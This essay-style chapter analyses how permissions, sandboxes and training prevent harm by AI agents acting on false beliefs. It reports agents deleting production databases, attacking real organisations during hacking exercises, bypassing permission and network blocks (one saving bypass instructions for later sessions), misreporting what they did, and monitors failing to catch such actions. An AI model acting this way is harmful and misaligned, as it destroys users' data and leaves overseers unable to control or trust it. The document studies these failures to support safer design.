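A rule that forces the agent to ask before every such deletion is worthwhile once the real error rate exceeds about 0.2%. The company doesn't have to know the rate precisely. Asking unnecessarily loses at most 2 points, while failing to ask can lose far more on average, so the rule makes sense for anyone who doubts that the agent is right at least 998 times in 1,000.

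Training could partly fix this through the agent's aims alone. An agent that weighed data loss twice as heavily as the company does would need slightly more than 99.9% confidence before deleting, so it would ask first. But its priorities would then differ from the company's, and it would ask too often wherever its confidence was justified. The more overconfident the agent was, the more heavily it would need to weigh data loss. The developer would be using one error to cancel another without knowing the size of either.

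### Why a missing permission works

If the agent's account can delete files only in the temporary folder, a command to delete `old_exports`, which is outside that folder, will fail no matter how confident the agent is.

The person who set the permission only had to know that routine clean-up rarely requires deleting anything outside the temporary folder, which is much easier to know than the contents of every directory. They didn't have to foresee the mistake. However, the permission also blocks the agent when it is right. If `old_exports` really is a test copy, somebody has to approve the deletion or do it by hand.

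In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which Claude models attacked real organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation would have prevented the attacks whether a model thought its target was simulated, thought it had permission to attack, or didn't care.

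### Where the limit fails too

A limit that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs can still depend on the false information behind them, as the refund rule would if it relied on the same late shipping data as the agent. Suppose the agent and the deletion policy both rely on the company's inventory, which wrongly lists `old_exports` as temporary. If the inventory is wrong about 2% of directories, this policy prevents none of the resulting losses. A policy that used a separate source, also wrong 2% of the time but independently, would allow a mistaken deletion in only 0.04% of cases, well below the 0.2% at which a mandatory question becomes worthwhile. Whether the policy's source contains the same errors as the agent's therefore matters more than how accurate it is.

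In the hacking exercises, one error both misled the agents and removed the barrier that should have made their false beliefs harmless. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises wrongly assumed that the machines could not reach the internet, and the prompt given to the models included this assumption. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards it puts on released models, which is safe only if the exercise is properly contained.

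A reviewer can also share the agent's false belief. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted its repeated claim that the environment was simulated. The auto-mode classifier, which doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, would have intervened. This is only weak support for the decision to withhold the reasoning, because the same classifier mostly failed to block an internal research model's actions, which the reasoning monitors caught.

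People can make the same mistake, but the calculation above assumed that the administrator always gives the right answer. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and the administrator catches only 13.6% of its mistakes, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the average result of a mandatory question is about −9.5 points. That is hardly better than the −10.2 from letting the agent delete unasked. The administrator would have to catch about 60% of the mistakes to bring the average up to zero. A missing permission doesn't have this weakness unless somebody can grant it by clicking "approve".

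Finally, the agent may cause harm through actions it is allowed to take. A colleague's overnight job might store the only copy of its results in the temporary folder, where the maintenance agent may delete anything. The refund for the kettle was the same type of mistake. The limit doesn't prevent the loss in these cases, but it makes the loss smaller, because the agent can delete one night's results but not the customer database.

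### What the agent can be wrong about

Different false beliefs call for different limits. The table sorts them by subject.

| False belief about | Example | A limit that stops the action | A limit that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | `old_exports` is a test copy | No permission to delete outside the temporary folder | A policy that uses the same wrong inventory |
| Consequences | `cleanup.sh` removes only temporary files | A sandbox that covers everything the script does | A check on the script's name |
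| Authorization | The request covers another department's server | A credential that works on one server | A reviewer that reads consent into a vague request |
| Being in a test | The server is a mock-up, so nothing is at stake | Isolation from real systems | A monitor that accepts the agent's reasoning |

False beliefs about the state of the world are the easiest to guard against if the company knows in advance which objects matter. It can block the agent's access to those objects, so the agent can't change them because of a false belief. But the company may have forgotten some of them too. An allowlist handles forgotten directories better than a list of protected directories, because it denies access to everything not listed.

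*AI Agents and the Law (2025)* predicts that alignment training will make agents resist plans that conflict with it, but warns that an e-commerce agent that doesn't understand the consequences of its actions may still exceed its implied authority by accident. For example, a shopping agent might think it is reserving an item when it is buying one. A spending limit would stop the purchase or cap its cost, but a rule that checked whether the user had authorized "a reservation" would let it through.

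An agent may treat its ability to do something as evidence that it is allowed to do it. In one of the hacking incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Closing the network would have removed both its access and one of its two reasons for thinking the attack was allowed. Overly broad permissions can therefore help cause the false belief as well as allow the agent to act on it. The maintenance agent might similarly reason that the administrator would not have given it access to a server that it wasn't supposed to clean.

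A false belief about being in a test affects more of an agent's actions than the other false beliefs do. An agent that mistakes one directory for junk endangers only that directory. But if it thinks the whole company is fictional, its concern for the company's records no longer restrains any of its actions, because it sees no real records to protect. It could then behave exactly as an agent without good aims would, even if its own aims are excellent.

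### Whether the belief is sincere

The argument assumes that the agent really holds the false belief, which the hacking incidents show is hard to establish. Anthropic first wrote that the models had operated under a "false belief" about what the exercise covered, and concluded that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

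The investigators showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The investigators also reran the model from just before it committed to its attack, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of reruns with or without the new evidence. Only telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of reruns.

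Anthropic counts this as misalignment and calls it biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what it was already doing. An agent's eagerness to finish a task can influence what it believes, and the belief then serves as an excuse. Better aims would have corrected such a belief, which is a problem for the first step of the argument because that step treats aims and beliefs as separate inputs.

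Changing the evidence gives a rough test of sincerity. When investigators added clues that its attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, as an agent with a sincere false belief about its authority should. For the maintenance agent, a tester could place a file in `old_exports` that identifies the billing records and run the task again. An agent that had made an honest mistake would leave the directory alone. The result would matter a great deal to the developer deciding what to retrain, but the missing permission protects the records in either case.

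### False beliefs that confirm themselves

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which an agent doesn't learn from its mistakes. It adapts Berk–Nash rationalizability, a theory from economics about agents that act sensibly on a simplified model of the world, which may be unable to represent the truth. The agent acts, observes the results, and adopts whichever of its available models fits them best, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then chooses the best action according to that model. A behaviour can persist indefinitely if it produces evidence for the model that justifies it.

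Their first example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree with a false statement or correct it, and the user either rewards the answer or doesn't. The agent's model of users has a single number, θ. It assumes that users reward agreement with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both. If users really reward agreement with probability a and correction with probability c, and the agent agrees in a share q of its answers, its best-fitting estimate is

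θ = qa + (1 − q)(1 − c).

Suppose that users reward 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.6, concludes that corrections would please users only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. Because it never corrects anyone, it never learns that the true figure is 80%. An agent that starts by always correcting arrives at θ = 0.2 and keeps correcting. Where an agent ends up depends on whether it starts above or below 75% agreement. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent with this model is certain to settle on honesty only if users reward correction more than half the time and agreement less than half the time. An agent with an accurate model settles on honesty as long as users reward correction more often than agreement.

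The maintenance agent could make the same mistake about whether to ask before deleting. If it assumed that administrators who like fast work dislike interruptions, it would treat every administrator's satisfaction with a quick clean-up as evidence against asking. It would then keep deleting without asking even if administrators preferred to be asked.

### Beliefs about risk

A second model in the paper deals with risk. The agent chooses between a safe action worth V_H and a risky one worth V_S if it succeeds and V_F if it fails. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent thinks that the chance of failure is below

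(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

Xu and colleagues write about deception, where failure means that someone catches the agent, but the same mathematics applies to an agent that means well. With the values from the disk-space example, the threshold is (10 − 8) / (10 + 1,000), or about 0.2%. This is the same figure as before, but it is now a limit on the agent's own estimate of the risk.

The agent can represent only a certain range of risks, and when it takes the risky action often enough, its estimate moves to the value in that range closest to the true rate. If the true rate is 2%, three kinds of agent behave differently:

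- An overconfident agent can't imagine a risk above 0.1%. It sees 2% of its deletions go wrong, raises its estimate to 0.1%, and continues to delete.
- A conflicted agent can imagine anything from 0.05% to 5%. If it deletes, it learns the true rate and starts asking. But in this model the safe action gives no information about the risky one, so nothing rules out a return to an optimistic estimate.
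- A pessimistic agent can't imagine a risk below 1%. It always asks, and would do so even if deletion were perfectly safe.

The disk-space example differs from this model in two ways. Asking does provide information, because the administrator's answer shows whether the directory mattered. If the agent must always ask, the company also gets a record of how often the agent would have been wrong, which it could use to decide whether it still needs the rule. Deleting may provide less information than in the model. The agent reports success, and someone looks for the billing records three weeks later. Unless someone tells the agent or its developer that the records were deleted, even an agent willing to revise its beliefs would have nothing to learn from.

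Xu and colleagues tested both theoretical models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made false statements, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model either agreed or corrected them. It received a reward of 0 or 1 each time and could see its last ten choices and their results. As the theory predicts, the language models were reliably honest when correction usually earned a reward and agreement usually didn't. When both usually earned a reward, they sometimes got stuck on agreeing, and when neither did, they tended to switch back and forth. But repeating whatever has recently worked, and trying something else when it hasn't, would produce much the same pattern. The experiment therefore fits the theory but doesn't show that the language models hold the one-number view of users that the theory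 describes.

In the risk experiment, the models chose between reporting a security weakness for a certain 10 points and exploiting it, which earned 100 points if they weren't caught and lost 100 if they were. Exploiting had the higher expected score only when the chance of being caught was below 45%. Models in the overconfident condition exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught, while models in the pessimistic condition almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk of being caught.

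These results come from beliefs that the researchers created with system prompts. The overconfident prompt included a risk estimate below 10% and the words "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so the models may simply have been following an instruction to ignore the evidence. The experiment shows that a stated belief can override experience in determining a model's actions, but not that models form such beliefs by themselves or that training leaves them unable to imagine high risks. The mathematical result is sound for agents that fit its assumptions, but whether the maintenance agent fits them is an open question.

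### Could training solve the problem?

The most serious objection to the argument is that developers can also train an agent to judge its own beliefs well. A calibrated agent's confidence matches its accuracy, so when it claims to be 99.9% sure, it is wrong in one case in a thousand. If the maintenance agent were calibrated, it would be right to delete, and requiring it to ask first would lose the company about one point each time. Developers can also train agents to ask before taking any irreversible step. On this view, the risk of false beliefs justifies restrictions only until training improves.

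Some evidence suggests that training helps. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not covered. In a simulated version of the hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This was true, so their rates are difficult to interpret.

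Xu and colleagues go further and propose designing agents so that they can't form dangerously optimistic beliefs. Developers could include more examples of failure and caution in the training data, or build a separate risk-assessing module that can't output a probability below a fixed minimum. In the disk-space example, a minimum just above 0.2% would make the agent ask every time, provided the rest of the agent used the module's estimate. Like a mandatory question, this would remove the influence of the agent's own judgement, so the agent would ask even when deletion was safe.

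Calibration alone leaves three problems. First, a company can't easily verify it at the low error rates that matter. To be 95% sure that the agent's error rate is below 0.2%, the company would need about 1,500 deletions of this kind without a single error, and each error would destroy live data. Testing on mock directories would avoid those losses, but the result would apply only to mock directories. Second, an agent can be calibrated on average and badly calibrated in one place. If it never errs at 99 companies and is wrong 10% of the time at the hundredth, where someone mislabelled the archives, its overall error rate is still 0.1%. Third, a calibrated agent still makes mistakes at the rate it predicts, and some losses are so large that a company won't accept them even once in a thousand cases.

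Training an agent to ask first runs into the problem Christiano noticed, because the agent has to recognise when it should ask. "Ask before deleting anything important" fails if the agent thinks the billing records are unimportant. "Ask before deleting anything outside the temporary folder" is better, since the agent can follow it without judging how important the files are. But the operating system can also enforce a rule that simple, and will do so every time, whereas training only makes compliance likely.

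Defining alignment more broadly would not make the billing records any safer. If an aligned agent is one that actually does what its operator wants, then an agent that deletes the records is misaligned whatever it was trying to do, and no one could say that an aligned agent caused the loss. But a check for alignment in this sense would have to establish that the agent's beliefs were true, including its beliefs about directories the testers had never seen. The existing checks don't establish this, so they would be incomplete tests of alignment under the broader definition.

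The broader definition has one point in its favour. Even on Christiano's narrow reading, an agent that is trying to do what its operator wants will make some effort to find out what that is. If the maintenance agent could have identified the billing records by opening one file and didn't, its motives are open to question, and training is the natural remedy. The argument for restriction is strongest when the agent has been careful. Suppose it opened the directory, read the inventory and checked who had last used the files, but every source carried the same wrong label. A conscientious employee would have made the same mistake, and the records survive only if something that doesn't rely on that label prevents the deletion.

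## What is known about harm done by well-meaning agents

Researchers have tested agents against attackers far more often than they have tested them for accidental harm. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 40 benchmarks and found that they lean towards outside threats, such as prompt injection. Their list of risks separately includes an agent that pursues a harmless goal but takes the wrong action, such as paying the wrong account. In ToolEmu, an early benchmark of such errors that they cite, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

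They also describe how an agent can come to hold a false belief about what it is allowed to do without anyone misleading it. When a long session fills the space available for the prompt, the harness replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

Two studies from 2026 more directly examine harm that occurs without an attacker. One puts obstacles in the agent's way, and the other rewords the user's request.

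### Ordinary errors

For *Agent Meltdowns*, researchers at Cornell University gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and then made something go wrong. The agents ran in a container (a partly isolated operating system) that could fake a missing file or an overloaded website. The researchers mainly tested GPT-5, in four harnesses. They also ran smaller tests of Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and other OpenAI models, and a pilot of 80 runs with Claude Opus 4.8.

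Of 2,000 runs with an obstacle, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. In 406 successful runs without an obstacle, the researchers found only one. In the figures for all models except Claude, the rate depended heavily on the obstacle.

| Obstacle | Runs | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses further requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| File that only an administrator may read | 180 | 89.4% |
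| Local file doesn't exist | 180 | 80.6% |
| No permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web page doesn't exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page arrives incomplete | 180 | 14.4% |
| Script needs missing software | 180 | 10.6% |

With the last two obstacles, the agent could still deliver something useful by summarising the part of the page that arrived or reporting that the script had failed, which one version of the request explicitly invited. An agent that stopped at any of the other five had nothing to deliver. This fits the researchers' view that agents misbehave because they are too eager to finish, though they didn't vary this factor separately.

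The 65% includes behaviour that the agent planned or attempted but didn't complete, and some milder cases, such as switching off a security check to download a public file, so it isn't a rate of actual damage. Every run also hit an obstacle, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work. A language model labelled the runs. It agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they checked, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour.

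Only one of the researchers' 13 types of behaviour, false or unsupported claims, directly concerns what the agent believed. Their counts for GPT-5 add up to 1,108 behaviours of medium or high severity, of which 110 (10%) are of this type. Of those 110, 94 came from the Codex harness, and most of these were unsupported statements about missing web pages. The other types, which include searching unrelated files, contacting strangers and using administrator rights, look more like overeager action.

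In one run, the agent fairly clearly had a false belief. A web page was missing, so the agent tried a Google address that should have held a saved copy. It received a search page, treated the page's code as a table of data with 18 rows, analysed it, and reported success. Nothing in the run suggests that the agent wanted to deceive anyone, and it gained nothing from the meaningless table.

In another run, GPT-5.4 had to report one value from a file it had no permission to read. It searched the machine, found that it could act as administrator without a password, and printed all of the environment's settings, which included the value and the researchers' secret key for OpenAI's service. The agent knew about the barrier because the system had just refused it access. But it may still have believed that the user, by asking for the value, had allowed any means of getting it. The researchers recorded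 what the agents did but not what they believed about their authority, so we can't tell from their data whether an agent ignored the limits of its authority or misjudged them.

The same run shows why an agent must not be able to change its own permissions. The file was protected, but the agent's account could remove the protection. In the pilot, Claude Opus 4.8 met a similar block that it could get around. It worked out that the network was blocking one website, stopped, and noted the block in its memory file. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then prompted it to continue. It found a direct route around the block and saved instructions for using it where later sessions could read them.

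More reasoning effort didn't reduce the overall frequency of unsafe behaviour. Unsafe runs tended to be longer, so the researchers calculated the effect of having the harness stop every run at a fixed number of steps. This crude restriction wouldn't have worked well either. A limit of ten steps would have prevented 20% of the unsafe runs and cut short 11% of the successful runs without obstacles. A limit of three would have prevented 70% but cut short half of the successful ones.

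An agent that runs into an obstacle can also cause harm that no file permission would prevent. While the researchers were setting up the study, an agent running GPT-5.2 failed to find a text file on an academic's website, then read every text file in that person's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

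### Harmless instructions

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* varies the wording of requests but not the environment. The researchers, mostly at Ohio State University, began with 66 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. For each task, a language model described a harm that might plausibly occur and reworded the request to make that harm more likely, without asking for it. This produced 361 starting requests. If the agent behaved safely, the model used the record of the attempt to reword the request again, up to ten times. Other models checked that each request still sounded like something a well-meaning user might write.

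With this method, the researchers elicited unsafe behaviour from Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 73% of the starting requests about the operating system and up to 61% of those involving several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were up to 82% and 68%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, reached at least 85% in both groups, though on a smaller sample. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs each with the original wording, so the rewording probably caused the unsafe behaviour.

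These percentages come from a determined search, whereas a user writes one request rather than ten versions chosen for their effect. The automatic judge also overreported harm, since human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of a sample of its positive findings. A test of 117 confirmed requests on seven other agents, three times each, better indicates how general the problem is. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests led to unsafe behaviour at least once. All the agents are now more than six months old.

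The researchers excluded simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because they wanted cases where the agent worked purposefully towards a harmful result. The data still include another kind of honest mistake. In their main example, a user asks for a restricted account on a computer that accepts remote logins. The agent decides that the task requires password logins, and enables them for every account on the machine. The researchers call such cases failures of goal alignment. On Christiano's narrow definition, however, an agent that misreads a request in good faith is still aligned, so the same run would count as an honest mistake.

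Other examples are harder to classify. A user asked an agent to clean up "any untracked files" in a project and upload the result. Untracked files are those the version-control system has not yet recorded, and this project had no recorded history, so every file was untracked. The agent noticed this but followed the literal instruction anyway, running the clean-up command and uploading an empty project. It may have failed to see that the user would lose everything, which would be a false belief about consequences. Or it may have seen this and put the wording of the request first, which would be a failure to care about what the user wanted. The agent's actions are the same in both cases.

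### Deletions in production

Unlike staged tests, real incidents damage systems that people depend on. But they are less well recorded, and the people who report them usually have a stake in how they are described.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had directions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. It later said that it had "panicked", but that doesn't show what it had believed the command would do. If the freeze was still in its prompt, the agent disobeyed an instruction. It may also have acted on a false belief that the live database was a test copy, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

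The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data and, according to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, because the restore function worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had relied on that answer, he might have given up on data that still existed.

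The permission that allowed the deletion is easier to identify than the belief that led to it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and that this should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. Whatever it believed, an agent with credentials only for the development database could not have deleted the live data during the freeze.

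In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have given detailed accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. Its written rules told it not to guess, and not to run destructive version-control commands unless the user asked for them. When some login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

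When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". If this is true, the harm came from both a false belief and an overeager action. If the guess had been right, the agent would still have deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to touch, using a token meant for managing web domains. Because the guess was wrong, this small overreach led to the loss of a company's live data.

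Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. But the token the agent used was meant for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to production, and the agent could still have deleted the database with it. PocketOS would then have needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab describes Railway's account, workspace and project tokens as differing in where they work, not in which operations they allow.

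Railway (2026) responded by extending the 48-hour delay it already applied to deletions through its dashboard to requests sent by programs. The delay doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right token in advance, but somebody has to notice the mistake within two days. When Crane first described the incident, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps separate copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

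The incident closest to an honest mistake may be one involving Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club. He was using Claude Code to move another website onto the platform's cloud infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop "confused the automation about what was 'real'" and what was safe to delete. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates but instead destroyed the live platform, including a database with years of course data. The tool it used, Terraform, can create or remove a whole set of servers, networks and databases with one command. Grigorev explains how the database was later restored in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

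Here the user did want a clean-up, but the agent misjudged what was a duplicate. A credential that could not delete the live database would have protected it, as would separate infrastructure for the two sites. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against sharing infrastructure, and that Grigorev decided a second setup wasn't worth the cost or trouble.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same problem has occurred in aircraft software. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor, miscalibrated during an earlier repair, read 21 degrees too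 high. MCAS therefore repeatedly pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people after another false reading.

MCAS had no motives to correct, and it responded to the faulty angle reading as its designers intended. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew stopped the movements by switching off the electric motor that MCAS controlled. The faulty reading continued, but the software could no longer act on it.

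The US Federal Aviation Administration set out the repair in an airworthiness directive in November 2020. The new software compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree too much. This stops MCAS from acting on one sensor's false reading, but the aircraft loses the function altogether because the software can't determine which sensor is right. The comparison also wouldn't help if both sensors failed in the same way. The directive therefore also limits MCAS to acting once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and bars it from moving the tail so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

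The second change, like the cap on refunds, limits the effect of an error. MCAS will still sometimes act on a wrong reading, but the result stays within what the crew can handle. The comparison with agents is limited because MCAS did only one thing, so engineers could calculate how much tail movement a pilot can overcome, whereas nobody can calculate in the same way how much a general agent with a shell can do before the damage is beyond repair.

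### What stated reasoning shows about belief

The Lion Air investigators could establish what data MCAS was acting on because the flight recorder had stored the readings from both sensors. Language models leave no comparable record of the assumptions they act on, so no log entry records that the PocketOS agent took the volume to be part of staging. Investigators have only the agent's actions and any text it wrote, and the text's value as evidence depends on when the agent wrote it.

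Text written before an action is the better evidence of why a model acted. A model generates each command from everything that precedes it, including its own reasoning, so a sentence such as "this volume is only used in staging" can help produce the deletion that follows. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* uses such text to separate purposeful harm from slips, but calls it an imperfect proxy. It cites research in which models' written reasoning failed to reflect how they reached their answers, and the risk that models learn to disguise their reasoning. Operator gave no written reasoning, so the paper judges its purposes from its actions. Reasoning written in advance can also be an excuse, as it was in Anthropic's hacking incidents.

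An explanation written afterwards is much weaker evidence. The PocketOS agent wrote its "confession" in reply to an owner who had just lost his database and wanted to know why. A model in that position can construct a plausible account from the session record, as could a stranger who read it. "I guessed" may be accurate, but the agent would probably have written something similar even if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. The Replit agent's claim about the restore function shows that these explanations can be wrong even about facts the user can check.

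An agent that does not report an unsafe action may still have been aware of it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, 41% of the unsafe actions that agents completed were missing from their final reports. The share of unsafe behaviour that agents reported also depended heavily on the harness, the program around the model. With GPT-5 as the model throughout, it ranged from 54% in one harness to 86% in another.

The log from the run with the imaginary data table doesn't show whether the agent's false report was deliberate or careless. The agent logged that it had fetched the data successfully, but the text it had received began with the standard opening of a web page. It may have misread the page, or accepted the first result that allowed it to finish. Its report would count as a knowing falsehood under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, but most people reading the log would see it as carelessness.

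An investigator would learn more from rerunning the task with changed evidence, as suggested earlier for `old_exports`, than from any of these statements. If PocketOS or Cursor had saved the session, the investigator could restart the agent in a copy of the system many times from just before the deletion, and compare runs with and without a line stating that the volume holds live customer data. Even a clear difference would only show what this model tends to do in that situation, and could not prove what led to the actual deletion.

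## Whether the two mechanisms address different failures

A false belief is only one of the things that can make an agent dangerous. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions:

- Overeager action. For example, one agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
- Honest mistake. An agent might take a shared resource for a test copy.
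- Prompt injection. The planted instructions may be in a file, a web page or a tool result.
- Misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it has since counted the biased reasoning in its hacking incidents as misalignment.

Real incidents don't always have a single cause. Anthropic attributes an agent's deletion of a team's branches to overeagerness, but also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction.

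The list leaves out two other sources of harm. The user may want the harm, as when someone asks a coding agent to write ransomware. The agent may also do harm while staying within its permissions, as it did when it refunded the kettle. This second kind of harm can come from a mistake or a bad goal, but it needs its own row in the table because permission limits can't stop an action they allow.

| Source of harm | What training does | What restriction does |
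|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | Makes it rarer | Stops it where the limits match the grant |
| Honest mistake | Encourages checking and asking, but can't supply missing facts | Stops it whatever the agent believes, unless the limit relies on the same false information |
| Prompt injection | Makes the agent less likely to obey planted text | Blocks actions that planted text could cause |
| Misaligned model | May remove the bad aim, or only hide it | Holds until the agent finds a way around it |
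| Misuse by the user | Makes the agent refuse | Works if someone other than the user sets the limits |
| Harm within permissions | Improves the agent's judgement | Limits the size of the harm |

### What each mechanism does about each cause

OpenAI uses both mechanisms to protect users' data from agents that exceed their instructions. By default, Codex has no network access and can edit files only in the current workspace. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid actions that destroy data, according to the model's system card. In the card's results, as reproduced by OwnYourAI, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the score is the share of tests passed, failures fell from 34% to 12%.

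Training had not removed the problem by the summer of 2026, when several users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. One lost nearly everything on his Mac during a clean-up, and another lost a production database after the agent decided to run "destructive integration tests". Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox. This suggests that sandboxing helps, but the reports don't give a deletion rate for either mode, because nobody knows how many people used each one, and few users would publicise a deletion the sandbox had blocked.

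A restriction stops overeager action only where it matches what the agent was authorized to do. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. A rule that allows deployments would allow the second attempt unless it also forbade that option.

When an agent makes an honest mistake because it lacks a fact, as in the `old_exports` example, training can make it more careful, but a missing permission blocks the action even if the agent never learns that fact.

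To defend against prompt injection, developers train models to ignore instructions in tool results. Information-flow control can also block actions that untrusted text has influenced. Auto mode scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to hijack the agent. This safeguard combines features of both mechanisms, because the scan happens at runtime but the warning works only if the model heeds it.

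Simon Willison, a software developer, separates accidental damage from prompt injection and worries more about injection. The same miss rate is more dangerous against an attacker, who can keep trying. In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Accidents aren't designed to evade a check, so if they resembled those commands, about 11% of them would get through. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time.

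A misaligned model could search for gaps in the same way. Of the two mechanisms, only training could remove the model's bad goal, but good behaviour during training doesn't prove that the goal is gone.

Training is the usual defence against misuse. *Claude Code*, by hugobowne, reproduces figures from Anthropic's system card showing that Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of malicious coding requests, compared with 83.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed 92.8% of harmless and dual-use requests, compared with 93.8% for the older model, so the large gain in refusals came with only a small loss of usefulness.

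Whether a restriction prevents misuse depends on who controls it. The shop's refund rule stops a dishonest customer because the customer can't change it, but someone who runs a coding agent on their own computer can switch off the sandbox. Auto mode's classifier also judges most actions by what the user has authorised, so it offers less protection when a malicious user authorises the harm.

Better training helps prevent harm within an agent's permissions if the agent could have found out what it needed to know. An agent that asked the carrier about the late data might not have refunded the kettle. If the agent doesn't ask, the cap still limits the loss.

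### Authority used and authority granted

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, take the separation much further than this table does. They argue that developers have made a category error by using a method on agents that was designed for chatbots.

A chatbot does harm through what it writes. The harm is therefore a function of the output, and a developer can label harmful outputs and train the model not to produce them. An agent's command is different. `delete_user(7731)` is harmless as text, and whether running it does harm depends on the authority the user gave. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the grant, the agent has exceeded the grant when

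auth(a) ⊈ A.

The origin of the instruction matters too, because the same command can carry out the user's wish or an attacker's. According to Li and Zhao, the text the model reads contains neither the grant nor the instruction's origin, so training can't make the model act safely. They call an action aligned only if it meets three conditions:

- Competence: it accomplishes what the user intended.
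- Restraint: it uses no authority beyond the grant.
- Resistance: it doesn't obey a malicious request or a planted instruction.

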